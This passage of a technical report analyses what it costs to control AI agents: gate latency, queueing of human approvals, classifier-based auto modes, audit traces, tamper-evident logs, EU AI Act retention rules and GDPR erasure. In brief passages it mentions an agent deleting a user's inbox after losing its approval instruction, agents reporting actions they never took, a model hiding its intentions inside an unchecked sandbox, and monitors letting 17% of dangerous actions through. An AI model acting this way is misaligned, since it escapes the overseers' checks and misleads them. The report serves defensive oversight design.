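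Tail latency can change what a gate does. Suppose a company tests this gate with single requests, never sees a delay above 10 milliseconds, and sets the agent's program to stop waiting for the gate after half a second. At 64 simultaneous requests, more than one check in 20 would exceed that limit. The program would then treat a working gate as broken and fail open or closed, depending on what the designers chose.

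Model-based checks also occasionally take much longer than usual. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small classifier for prompts, had a median delay of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but its 99th percentile was 326.

Al Shehri advises companies to plan for the slowest requests and to run more copies of the gate when traffic grows. Copies are easy to add because the gate does not accumulate data about past requests, and its memory use hardly changed during the test. Al Shehri also recommends admission control, which limits how many requests may wait at once. This keeps the delay short for admitted requests, but designers have to decide what happens to the rest.

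### Waiting for a person

People are the slowest part of the system, so a faster computer does not help. Besanson models escalations with M/M/c, a standard formula from queueing theory. The first M means that escalations arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The second M means that the time per decision follows an exponential distribution, with many short decisions and a few long ones. The c is the number of reviewers.

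The average wait before a reviewer opens a case is

W = P / (cμ − λ),

where

- λ is the average number of escalations per hour,
- μ is the number of cases that one reviewer can decide per hour,
- cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity, in cases per hour, and
- P is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a new case arrives. It follows from c and from the share of time the reviewers are occupied, λ/(cμ).

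Suppose the purchasing agent escalates 10 orders an hour and a manager needs 5 minutes on average to decide one. Then λ is 10 and μ is 12. A single manager is busy 10/12 of the time, so P is 0.83. The spare capacity is 2 cases an hour, and the average wait is 0.83/2 hours, or 25 minutes. With two managers, P falls to 0.245 and the spare capacity rises sevenfold to 14 cases an hour, so the average wait is about 1 minute.

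The reversibility window in this example is 10 minutes. The probability that a case waits longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). For this window (t = 1/6 hour), the probability is 60% with one manager and 2.4% with two.

Those percentages cover only the time before a manager opens the case. In Besanson's design, the 600 seconds run until the decision arrives, so they also include the time a manager spends reading the order. The last column of the table includes that reading time.

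| Managers | Average wait before review | Not yet opened after 10 minutes | Not yet decided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 minutes | 60% | 72% |
| 2 | 1 minute | 2.4% | 19% |
| 3 | 8 seconds | 0.1% | 14% |

Besanson calls an escalation too slow if the average wait exceeds the window. With two managers, the average wait is well within the window, but almost a fifth of decisions would still come too late. The share of cases decided in time is a better measure. Adding a third manager barely raises that share, because under these assumptions 13.5% of decisions take more than 10 minutes even if a manager starts at once. To raise it much further, the company would have to extend the window or make orders quicker to judge, for example by showing the competing quotes next to the request.

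The calculation assumes that late orders stay in the queue until somebody decides them, whereas Besanson's system refuses an order after 600 seconds. If expired orders leave the queue at once, the share that one manager fails to decide in time falls from 72% to about 30%. About three orders an hour would still be refused only because the manager was busy. The average wait for one manager would also halve, to 12.5 minutes, if every decision took exactly 5 minutes rather than varying. On the other hand, the formula assumes that managers only review orders and never take a break.

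Bursts of work are a more serious problem. An agent might process a week's requests on Monday morning and escalate ten large orders within a few seconds. The average is still 10 escalations an hour, but at 5 minutes each, one manager can decide only two within the window, and two managers can decide four. The system refuses the rest, even if the managers are free for the next hour. The company could avoid this by having the agent submit its orders gradually, or by allowing a longer window when suppliers' quotes permit it.

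The queue also becomes much longer as a manager approaches full capacity. With 11 escalations an hour instead of 10, the average wait for one manager rises from 25 to 55 minutes, and with 12 it grows without limit. Besanson concludes that a company cannot choose an escalation rule separately from the number of people who will handle the cases. If lowering the approval threshold from €50,000 to €40,000 produces two more escalations an hour and the company hires nobody, most orders above the threshold will expire, even though the policy might look stricter.

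A saturated queue is another reason to put the rules in the agent's prompt as well, since this can reduce escalations. In this example, halving them would help less than adding a second manager. With 5 escalations an hour, one manager would still miss the deadline in 31% of cases, while two managers with 10 escalations an hour would miss it in 19%. Besanson says that halving escalations helps more than extra staff, but it would beat adding one person only in a larger team. It may well be cheaper, though.

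### Ways to cut the delay

The most effective way to reduce delay is to check fewer actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file, and that users approve 93% of these requests. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

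Trębacz and colleagues report a typical sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within its sandbox, a restricted area where it may work freely. The other 720 went to a reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. If the model took 5 seconds per review, the 720 reviews would take an hour of computer time. A person taking 30 seconds per review would need six hours, plus the time before they noticed each request. A reviewing model can therefore save a lot of time if it replaces a person, even though it is slower than a coded rule.

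The drawback of exempting actions from review is that nobody checks them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could do harm within the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Users can also make the exempt group too large. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. Anthropic cancels such broad permissions when a user switches to auto mode, but admits that its list of them will never be complete.

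A related method is to use a fast check to decide which cases need a slow one. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses coded checks that take less than 10 milliseconds for a whole task, and calls a language model only when those checks are inconclusive. The model takes 1.2 seconds per decision, and an average task contains two actions. Judging every action with the model would add 2.4 seconds per task, but the system consulted it on only 3.1% of actions, which reduced the average to 0.073 seconds. An action that goes to the model still waits the full 1.2 seconds, so here too the average understates the longest delays.

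Anthropic's classifier has two stages for the same reason. The first gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking, which stops 8.5% of harmless actions. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons in writing before it decides. This reduces false blocks to 0.4%, but it also releases some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. The sample is small, with 17% being only about nine actions, but Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

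Caching saves time by storing results for later use. Both stages of Anthropic's classifier receive almost the same prompt, so the second can reuse most of the processing from the first. *VIGIL* (2026) applies caching to the rules themselves. It uses a language model to translate an agent's written instructions into a formal policy, then checks actions against that policy with a logic solver. The whole process took 4.38 seconds per run, but translation accounted for 92.5% of that, and a company can store the translated policy. The remaining check takes 0.27 seconds. Stored results can go out of date, so the company has to decide how long each one remains valid. If the purchasing gate relies on yesterday's sanctions check, it will approve an order today even if the supplier was added to the sanctions list overnight.

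Checks can also run in parallel with the work they check. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, checks on the user's input start at the same time as the model by default, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. But by the time a check fails, the model may have used paid tokens or run a tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to finish the check first if starting the agent would be too expensive or too risky. The purchasing company could safely screen a department's request while the model compares suppliers, but it would have to wait for the gate to compare the amount with €50,000 before sending an order.

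Independent checks can run in parallel. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of errors when a check running in parallel changes the text. For example, if one check removes customers' names while another is sending the same text to an outside service, the result depends on which finishes first.

Some systems act before the full review is complete. *Protect* (2025), a guard model for companies, takes a median of 65 milliseconds to decide on text. The gateway then blocks or forwards the request while the model writes an explanation for the log, too late to change the decision. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI sometimes goes further and shows users content while its slower safety model is still reviewing it. OpenAI can then intervene if the model finds a problem. This works for text on a screen because OpenAI can remove it,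 but it would work for a purchase only if the supplier still accepted cancellations when the review ended.

None of these methods makes a person decide faster, but a task can wait for approval without keeping a computer busy. OpenAI's toolkit can save the state of a paused run and resume it after somebody approves the action, even much later. By then the supplier may have changed the price or sold the workstations, so the gate should check the order again before it goes out.

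## What must be recorded, and how much storage does it take?

A company that saves the state of a paused order needs that record only until the order resumes. To explain the order a year later, it needs a trace designed for that purpose, because it can't go back and record what the system didn't keep.

### What a trace has to contain

Suppose the workstations for €62,000 turn out to be overpriced. An investigator wants to know why the agent chose that supplier and why a manager agreed. The trace should contain:

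- the input, meaning the department's request word for word, with its time and sender
- the retrieved material, such as the price lists that the agent's program gave the model, as they stood that day
- the versions of the prompt and of the purchasing rules
- the model's identifier, as the provider reported it, and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the answer
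- the output, including proposals that the gate refused
- every tool call, with the tool's response
- every check, with the values it compared and the result
- every human ruling, with the person's name, the time and what the screen showed them

The tool's response needs its own entry because an agent may report an order that it never placed. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for AI agents that coordinate hospital care, for example by finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. As a principle, the system treats an agent's text as an explanation and never as proof that the work is done. It is a proof of concept that no hospital has yet used on live patients, but its record format is unusually detailed. The record lists each option the system rejected and the reason, which in one worked example is that the patient's insurance does not cover the facility.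 The record also identifies the exact build of the software that ran the checks.

In *Traccia*, a paper about their own company's product, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) want the trace to include the agent's reasoning steps and the effects of any code it ran. A company that uses an external model may be unable to record the reasoning, because the provider can withhold it. The product builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each unit of work, such as a model call, becomes a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the span that caused it. The spans form a tree, so an investigator can work back from a bad order to the price list behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls for an entry at every handoff between agents that share a task.

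It is safer for the program to write one entry before an action and another with the result. If it writes its only entry after an order has gone out, a crash in between leaves the order without a record. With two entries, the investigator can find an interrupted order by looking for an entry that has no result. Designers also have to decide whether the agent may continue when the log is full or unreachable, the same choice between failing open and failing closed that they face with a gate.

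### Reconstructing a decision and rerunning it

With a complete trace, the investigator can reconstruct the decision by establishing what the model received, what it returned, which checks ran and who approved the order. Rerunning the decision to see whether the same order comes out is much less reliable.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the program that runs it normally picks among them at random. The same prompt may therefore lead to a different supplier. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most probable word, but a hosted model's answers can still vary. The provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect how numbers are rounded. A rounding difference can decide between two almost equally probable words, which changes the rest of the reply.

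Providers also retire old versions of their models. A year later, the version that proposed the order may be gone, and the company never had a copy. The investigator could send the old prompt to the current version a hundred times and count how often it picks the same supplier, but the result would apply only to the current version.

The coded checks are easier because, given the amount and the right version of the rule, the gate returns the same answer every time. Wu and colleagues use this to test changes. Before a new rule takes effect, developers run it on stored transactions to see what it newly allows and blocks. A company that wanted to lower its approval threshold to €40,000 could use the same method to find out how many more of last quarter's orders would have gone to a manager.

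Source material that can change has to be stored, not just linked to. ClinGuard's sample record contains a set of database queries and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. One of the queries asks for the patient's latest creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. A year later, the same query would return a newer result. The hash would show that the data had changed, but not what the old value was, so the hospital also has to keep the data.

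The fingerprint is also useful before an action. Wu and colleagues attached out-of-date fingerprints to 200 proposals for simulated patients, and ClinGuard's checks caught at least 99% of them. A purchasing gate could use the same method to detect that a supplier had changed its prices while an order was awaiting approval.

### How much space the records take

A company whose systems make a million model calls a day, and which stores 20 KB for each (enough for about 3,000 words of plain text), would record 20 GB a day. Over six months, or 183 days, that adds up to about 3.7 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Backup copies and search indexes multiply the figure, and scanned invoices or sound recordings would take far more space than text.

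Agents can need much more, because a model keeps no memory of its own between calls. At each step, the agent's program typically sends the whole conversation so far. Suppose every step adds 4 KB. The first call then contains 4 KB, the second 8 KB and the hundredth 400 KB. If the trace stores the full context each time, a run of 100 steps takes

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 4 × 5,050 = 20,200 KB,

or about 20 MB. If it stores only what each step added, the run takes 4 × 100 = 400 KB, or 0.4 MB. For a run of n steps, full copies take (n + 1)/2 times as much space, so the difference grows with the length of the run. If the company's million daily calls consisted of 10,000 such runs, it would store 202 GB a day with full copies and 4 GB with additions.

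Storing only additions works as long as the program never changes the earlier part of the conversation. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox had compressed its earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval. A log of additions would still contain that instruction, so an investigator who rebuilt the context from it would wrongly conclude that the model still had the instruction in its context when it deleted the emails. The program therefore has to store the full context again after every compression. It can also store a hash of the full context at each step, which takes 32 bytes with SHA-256 and lets an investigator check that the rebuilt context is correct.

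The same method saves space when log entries share documents. If a thousand orders use the same rulebook and price list, the company can store each document once and put only its hash in the thousand entries. It must keep each document for as long as any entry refers to it.

### Storage or search

Storing the records is cheap, but making them searchable usually costs more. Cloud prices vary by company and region, so the calculation below uses round figures close to large American providers' recent prices: $0.02 per gigabyte per month for storage, and $0.50 per gigabyte to load records into a log service and index them.

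Once the company with a million calls a day has six months of records, it stores about 3,660 GB, which costs $73 a month. It also adds about 610 GB a month, which costs $305 to index in full. At these prices, storing a gigabyte for 25 months costs as much as indexing it once. Storage would cost more than indexing for records kept for ten years, although cheaper archive storage exists for rarely opened files.

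The company can avoid most of the indexing cost by indexing only the fields people search by, such as the order number, the amount, the rule and the approver. If these take up 1 KB of each 20 KB record, the indexing cost falls to about $15 a month and raw storage becomes the larger cost. But nobody can then search the full texts quickly, for instance to find every prompt that mentioned a certain supplier.

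Storing the trace costs little compared with running the model. If each call cost a tenth of a cent, a million calls a day would cost about $30,000 a month, while storing and indexing every record would cost less than $400. The price of storage is a poor reason to keep only a sample of the records, as performance monitoring often does. A sample of one in a hundred would probably omit the order that somebody later needs to explain.

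### Detecting changes to the log

An investigator also has to know whether somebody has edited the trace. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1),

where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Suppose an employee changes the amount in entry 500 from €62,000 to €49,000 to hide a missing approval. The hash of entry 500 no longer matches, and if the employee replaces it, the link to entry 501 fails. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every later hash.

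Somebody who controls the whole log can do that. ClinGuard therefore adds a digital signature to every entry, so a forger also needs the signing key. Wu and colleagues concede that signatures do not stop a privileged insider from cutting off the end of the log, or replacing both the log and the program that verifies it. They also call for write-once storage, a read-only copy for the people who oversee the system, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. If the company published the hash every hour, an insider could rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

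The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If an employee approves an order with a colleague's password, the log will name the colleague as the approver. The chain also cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded, because the existing entries still form a valid chain. A valid chain is evidence that the records have not changed since the system wrote them, but Naik and colleagues go too far in describing such records as "immutable ground truth". To check whether the records are true and complete, an auditor still needs outside records such as suppliers' invoices.

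This protection takes very little computing time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding an entry took a median of 0.032 to 0.039 milliseconds. The time did not increase as the log grew from 100 to 100,000 entries, because each new entry needs only the hash of the previous one. Verification takes longer for longer logs because the program has to recompute every link. Verifying 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. At that rate, a day's million entries would take about 7 seconds, and six months' worth about 20 minutes.

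When 32 clients used ClinGuard at once, the logging stage took a median of 9.1 milliseconds, roughly 250 times as long as in the separate test. The researchers do not explain the difference, and they ran everything on a single workstation, so a company would have to measure its own system. Even 9.1 milliseconds is negligible next to the model call, which took a median of 26.8 seconds in the same test.

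### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A purchasing agent that compares workstations would probably not count as high-risk, although Besanson's sample approval rule cites the Act as its source.

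The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, so a company that builds a high-risk system around an external model can itself be a provider. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system. The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For deployers, it also follows the European Commission's *Article 26*.

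| Article | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | The provider keeps technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system enters the market or service |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control | At least 6 months |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control | At least 6 months |

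Logs must be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Banks and other financial institutions must keep them as part of the records they maintain under financial services law.

Article 12 requires the system to record events that help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require companies to store full prompts or model settings, so a log could comply with the Act and still contain too little information to reconstruct a decision.

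These retention periods also leave a gap. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, the provider must still have the documents that describe how the system works, but the employer may already have deleted the record of what the system did with that application. A company that expects complaints or lawsuits has to keep these records for as long as people can bring them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

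Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives a company a reason to launch early and change little. The transitional rule does not specify whether giving an agent a new external model counts as a significant design change.

### Keeping records and erasing them

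A detailed trace of an AI system often contains personal data, such as employees' names or the text of a job application. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, so they cannot lawfully record everything in such a trace and keep it indefinitely. People can often demand that a company erase their data, with exceptions such as data the company must keep by law. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

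The simplest remedy is to keep personal data out of the agent's requests, so that it doesn't have to be erased from their logs. ClinGuard's sample rules allow queries to outside sources of medical evidence to include the type of insurance and the kind of destination, but not the patient's name, date of birth or address.

For the data that remain, erasure conflicts with the hash chain, because deleting a name from an old entry breaks the chain just as a forgery would. Designers can solve this by storing the contents outside the chain. ClinGuard already partly does this, with a chain of short "envelopes" that hold hashes of the full records. If a company deletes a full record, the chain remains valid and the envelope still proves that a record existed at that time.

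A hash of a short text, such as a telephone number, can still reveal the text, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, provided the company destroys that value along with the record. The company can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which also makes the backup copies unreadable. With either method, erasure removes evidence an investigator could use. The company can still show that it made a decision and which checks ran, but perhaps not what the model read.

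In 2020, before AI agents were common, Supreeth Shastri and colleagues published GDPRbench, a set of tests that measure how such duties affect databases holding personal data. Adding features such as encryption, access logs and automatic deletion slowed ordinary work about fivefold on Redis and twofold on PostgreSQL, two widely used databases. Storage grew because each item needed extra data about its owner, purpose and expiry date. In the standard test, the database took up 3.5 times as much space as the personal data alone, and almost 6 times as much when PostgreSQL also indexed the extra data.

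Those ratios do not apply to a trace. The test used tiny items, with 25 bytes of extra data for every 10 bytes of personal data, and the same 25 bytes would add about 0.1% to a 20 KB entry. The slowdown matters less because Redis normally answers in well under a millisecond, while an agent's model takes seconds to respond. A company would still need to find all the data about one person, and if it files its trace only by order number, it would have to search every record to answer a request for erasure.

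### When a court suspends deletion

A lawsuit can also force a company to keep data it was scheduled to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for copyright violations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

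Until then, OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API records within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the free version and several paid versions, and most API customers. It did not cover the versions for large companies and universities, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, and appealed. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that the court thought even short-lived data can matter once a lawsuit has begun, for example to judge whether a sample is biased. The court considered it too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI and refused to reconsider the order.

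The two sides later agreed to end the duty, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of websites that the news publishers had named.

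In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the judge had told OpenAI to hand over 88 million of the logs. In July the news publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

A lawsuit that does not involve the purchasing company may force a provider to keep the company's prompts for longer than the contract suggests. A zero-retention agreement prevented this in OpenAI's case, but such an agreement also leaves the provider without a copy of the conversation, so nobody can fill gaps in the company's own trace. The company also needs a way to suspend deletion in its own systems, preferably for selected records, in case a court orders it to preserve them.

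## What do the controls cost to build, and when do they repay it?

Delay and storage are running costs. A company also has to pay people to write the rules, connect the controls to every path by which the system can act, test them, recalibrate them when conditions change and maintain them. Researchers have measured parts of this work, mostly in ordinary software such as databases.

### Where the effort goes

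The rule that orders of €50,000 or more need approval takes minutes to code. Finding out which rules help takes longer, because a sensible-looking rule can make the work worse. When Prifti and colleagues first put a coding agent under a general process that encouraged it to write a specification before fixing a bug, the agent made larger changes and fixed fewer bugs. They saw the problem because they were testing on bugs with known solutions, and they replaced the process with one that required the smallest possible change. A company without such a test might have kept the harmful process.

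Connecting every path to a control can take years. The X server, which manages windows on many Unix and Linux computers, originally could not stop one program from reading another's window. The US National Security Agency began adding permission checks in early 2003. *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2006) reports that the work took about two years. *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement* (Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy, 2012) reports that the checks reached users only in 2007, and that the next version had to add checks for kinds of data that developers had overlooked.

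Most of the difficulty was in deciding where to put the checks. The X server's code touches sensitive data in 9,133 places, and its developers had no agreed definition of which operations need permission. Muthukumaran and colleagues wrote a tool that follows users' requests through the code and marks where a request determines which object the program uses or what the program does to that object. The tool cut the number of statements a programmer has to consider by about 90%.

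With earlier tools, Ganapathy and colleagues needed only a few hours of manual work to add checks to the X server's window operations. This was a smaller job than the one that took two years, because windows accounted for 22 of the 59 kinds of operation on the NSA team's list, and the researchers could start from that list instead of drawing it up themselves.

The cost also depends on how the existing code is structured. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) added the same kind of access rules to two widely used databases. In PostgreSQL, all permission checks pass through one function, so one new connection was enough. MySQL spreads its checks over about 15 functions, and the researchers had to change every one. The plugins took about 1,500 lines of code for MySQL and 1,100 for PostgreSQL, plus about 800 inside the databases.

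MySQL needed only about a third more plugin code, but it had many more code paths where a check could be missed. Some of its administrative commands, such as the one that locks tables, still run without checking the new rules. An agent's builder faces the same problem if the agent can run shell commands and open web pages as well as call tools, because each route needs its own control.

Testing has to cover the controls as well as the agent. Prifti and colleagues simulated four voting policies for their validators and got identical results from all four because a bug counted warnings as approvals. Every task would still have had its validation and token, so a trace would have looked normal.

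Gates that rely on statistics need recalibrating too. Al Shehri tuned the fraud gate on a sample of 20,000 transactions, then used the same settings on the full dataset. The gate sent about 2,825 requests for extra treatment, and its interception rate fell to 40%. After recalibration it sent only 25. Yet the new settings were almost identical to the ones tuned on the small sample, so either the gate is extremely sensitive to small changes in its settings or something else differed between the two runs.

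Maintenance is the easiest part to neglect. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute for *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* and found that teams often assessed risks once and never returned to them. Much of the work was manual. One interviewee's team had gone through a large collection of images to check that none showed a person. In the purchasing company, somebody has to update the controls whenever the agent gets a new tool, a manager leaves or the ordering software changes its format.

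### Is it cheaper to build controls early?

Companies that sell AI governance software often say that building controls in from the start costs less than adding them later. Lumenova AI's *Why Retrofitting Agentic AI Guardrails Costs More Than Building Them* (2026) makes the claim in its title. *Build vs. Buy AI Governance* (2026), from Openlayer, which sells an alternative to building in-house, says that in-house governance typically costs $800,000 to $1.2 million a year and takes 12 to 18 months to produce audit-ready documents.

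IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also argues in *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine* that early governance reduces cost at every stage. In *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026), David Menninger of the research firm ISG says that retrofitting has been the biggest governance cost in many companies. These are judgements from people who see many projects, not measurements. Most of the support for the claim that early governance saves money in AI comes from vendors and analysts. A proper test would compare similar systems that received the same controls at different times, and nobody seems to have published one.

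Software engineers have long held a similar belief, that a fault costs far more to fix the later a team finds it. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to one 1981 book and related work by its author. They found only nine sources with data from real projects, and most of the underlying data were no longer available. One later article cited nine "studies" of the effect, but only the 1981 book used real project data. Most of the others used invented examples or gave no source.

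Menzies and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The median time to resolve a mistake in the requirements was 13 minutes if developers found it while reviewing the requirements and 24 minutes if they found it while testing the whole system. The classic claims predicted an increase of 37 to 250 times. The observed increase was not statistically significant because repair times varied so much.

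The study has important limits. Most projects were small, with a median length of 61 days, and the data stop before delivery, so they leave out the cost of repairing a product that customers already use. All the projects followed a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers, and teams that adopt such a method may be unusually careful. More importantly, correcting a mistake in 24 minutes is a different job from adding a control that touches every action, which took years on the X server.

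Some controls have been easy to add late. *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS* (2015) describes adding a new way to decide who may see a patient's data in a medical records system. The change was much easier because the existing permission checks were all in one unit of code. *Retrofitting Security into a Web-Based Information System* (2014) found that waiting had an advantage, because developers who already had a working program and automated tests could choose the most effective protections for their budget and check that they had not broken anything. But the same study warns that adding security late becomes much harder if the program is not divided into clear modules.

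The evidence supports giving every action one common route early, because finding scattered routes later is slow and error-prone. The trace should also start early, since nobody can recover missing records. The rules themselves can often wait until the company has seen what the agent does. If a company builds an elaborate approval process for a pilot project and then cancels the pilot, it loses the money it spent on that process. A common route with one simple gate costs little, and the company can add more rules later.

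### A cost model for a gate

Al Shehri provides a way to calculate whether a gate is worth running. Its "governance efficiency" is

η = cost of the errors the gate intercepts / (cost of delay + cost of false blocks + cost of remediation).

A ratio above 1 means that the gate saves more than it costs to run. The gate can also remediate an output instead of releasing or blocking it, which in this test meant generating an explanation and flagging the output. Each millisecond of delay costs 0.001 units, each false block costs 1 unit and each remediation costs 0.5 units.

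The test used 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Al Shehri trained a fraud model on the earliest 227,845 and tested it on the remaining 56,962, as a bank would have to do. The model made 27 mistakes in the test period, most of them missed frauds. Al Shehri added 100 artificial transactions to these, made by multiplying the values in real transactions by 8 and adding noise. They represent inputs so unlike the training data that nobody should rely on the model's answer.

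The result depends on what counts as harm. If releasing any unreliable output counts, even when the prediction happens to be right, the ratio of savings to cost is 4.52. If only wrong predictions count, the ratio is 0.51 or 0.69, depending on the cost assigned to them, so the gate costs more than it saves.

The published figures are enough to reconstruct the 4.52. The gate caught 104 errors worth 10 units each, or 1,040 in total. Dividing 1,040 by 4.52 gives a running cost of about 230 units, which breaks down as follows.

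| Cost | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 57,062 requests × 3.74 ms × 0.001 | 213 |
| Remediation | 25 × 0.5 | 12.5 |
| False blocks | the remainder | about 4 |
| Total | 1,040 / 4.52 | about 230 |

Delay makes up 93% of the cost, so the result depends heavily on the rate assigned to it. At 0.001 units per millisecond, a second of waiting costs as much as blocking a good transaction. That rate may be right for a trading system, but few shoppers would notice a delay of 3.74 milliseconds. If delay cost nothing, the ratio would rise from 4.52 to about 60. At five times the assumed rate, the ratio would fall just below 1, and the gate would run at a loss.

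The less favourable results also depend on the price assigned to delay. If each of the 16 wrong predictions that the gate intercepted is worth 10 units, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.51 implies a cost of about 314 units. Without the 213 units for delay, the cost would be about 100 and the ratio 1.6, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if only wrong predictions counted. The gate would do much worse on a busy server, since the delays in the load test were far longer than 3.74 milliseconds.

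The weight given to delay, rather than a 13-fold improvement in the gate, also appears to explain why the complete gate scored 57.6 instead of 4.52 in the paper's ablation, a test that removes parts of a system one at a time. The measured delay there was only 0.028 milliseconds per request, which comes to 1.6 units in total. Adding the other 17 or so units gives about 18, and 1,040 / 18 is 58.

### How often the gate has something to catch

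The gate intercepted 99 of the 100 artificial transactions, but only 5 of the 27 ordinary mistakes. Its success depends on how unusual the inputs are. When Al Shehri multiplied the values by 5 instead of 8, the gate caught 69% of the artificial transactions. It caught 14% at a factor of 3 and 2% at a factor of 2. At a factor of 2, it would have intercepted about seven errors worth 70 units, while the delay alone cost 213, so the ratio of benefit to cost would have been at most 0.33.

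Whether the gate pays for itself also depends on how often severely distorted transactions occur. Al Shehri chose to add 100. At the stated prices, the gate would break even at about 18 in 57,000. It would lose money at a bank that sees two a month and save money at one whose data feed regularly breaks.

Al Shehri says that the gate was tuned on one half of the evaluation data and tested on the other. But the gate's decisions add up to 57,062, which is the entire test period plus the 100 artificial transactions. If some of the same transactions were used for tuning, the results are probably too favourable.

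A gate that hardly checks anything can also have a high ratio. When Al Shehri removed the check for unusual inputs, interception of the artificial transactions fell from 99% to 1%, but the ratio rose to 480 because the gate now cost almost nothing. For instance, intercepting one error worth 10 units at a total cost of 0.021 units gives a ratio of about 480. Al Shehri concludes that a company should report the ratio together with the share of errors intercepted, and should set a minimum for that share before it tunes the gate.

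Tuning for the best ratio can remove checks that the law requires. In the test, missing records of an output's origin were unrelated to whether the prediction was wrong, so the tuning gave the check for those records no weight. Forcing the gate to give that check 20% of the weight lowered the ratio by 5.5%. Raising the weight to 30% lowered the ratio by 24.5% and reduced interception from 97% to 84%. If the obligation is absolute, Al Shehri recommends a separate veto, so that a good score on the other checks cannot make up for a missing record.

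The ratio leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the gate. Suppose the purchasing company spends €60,000 on a gate and €20,000 a year on its upkeep. If the gate prevents €70,000 of bad orders a year, and false blocks and delays cost €10,000, the company gains €40,000 a year and recovers its investment in 18 months. If the gate prevents only €30,000 of bad orders a year, the savings are three times the cost of false blocks and delays, but upkeep takes the remaining €20,000 and the company never recovers its investment.

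### Checking before release, or afterwards

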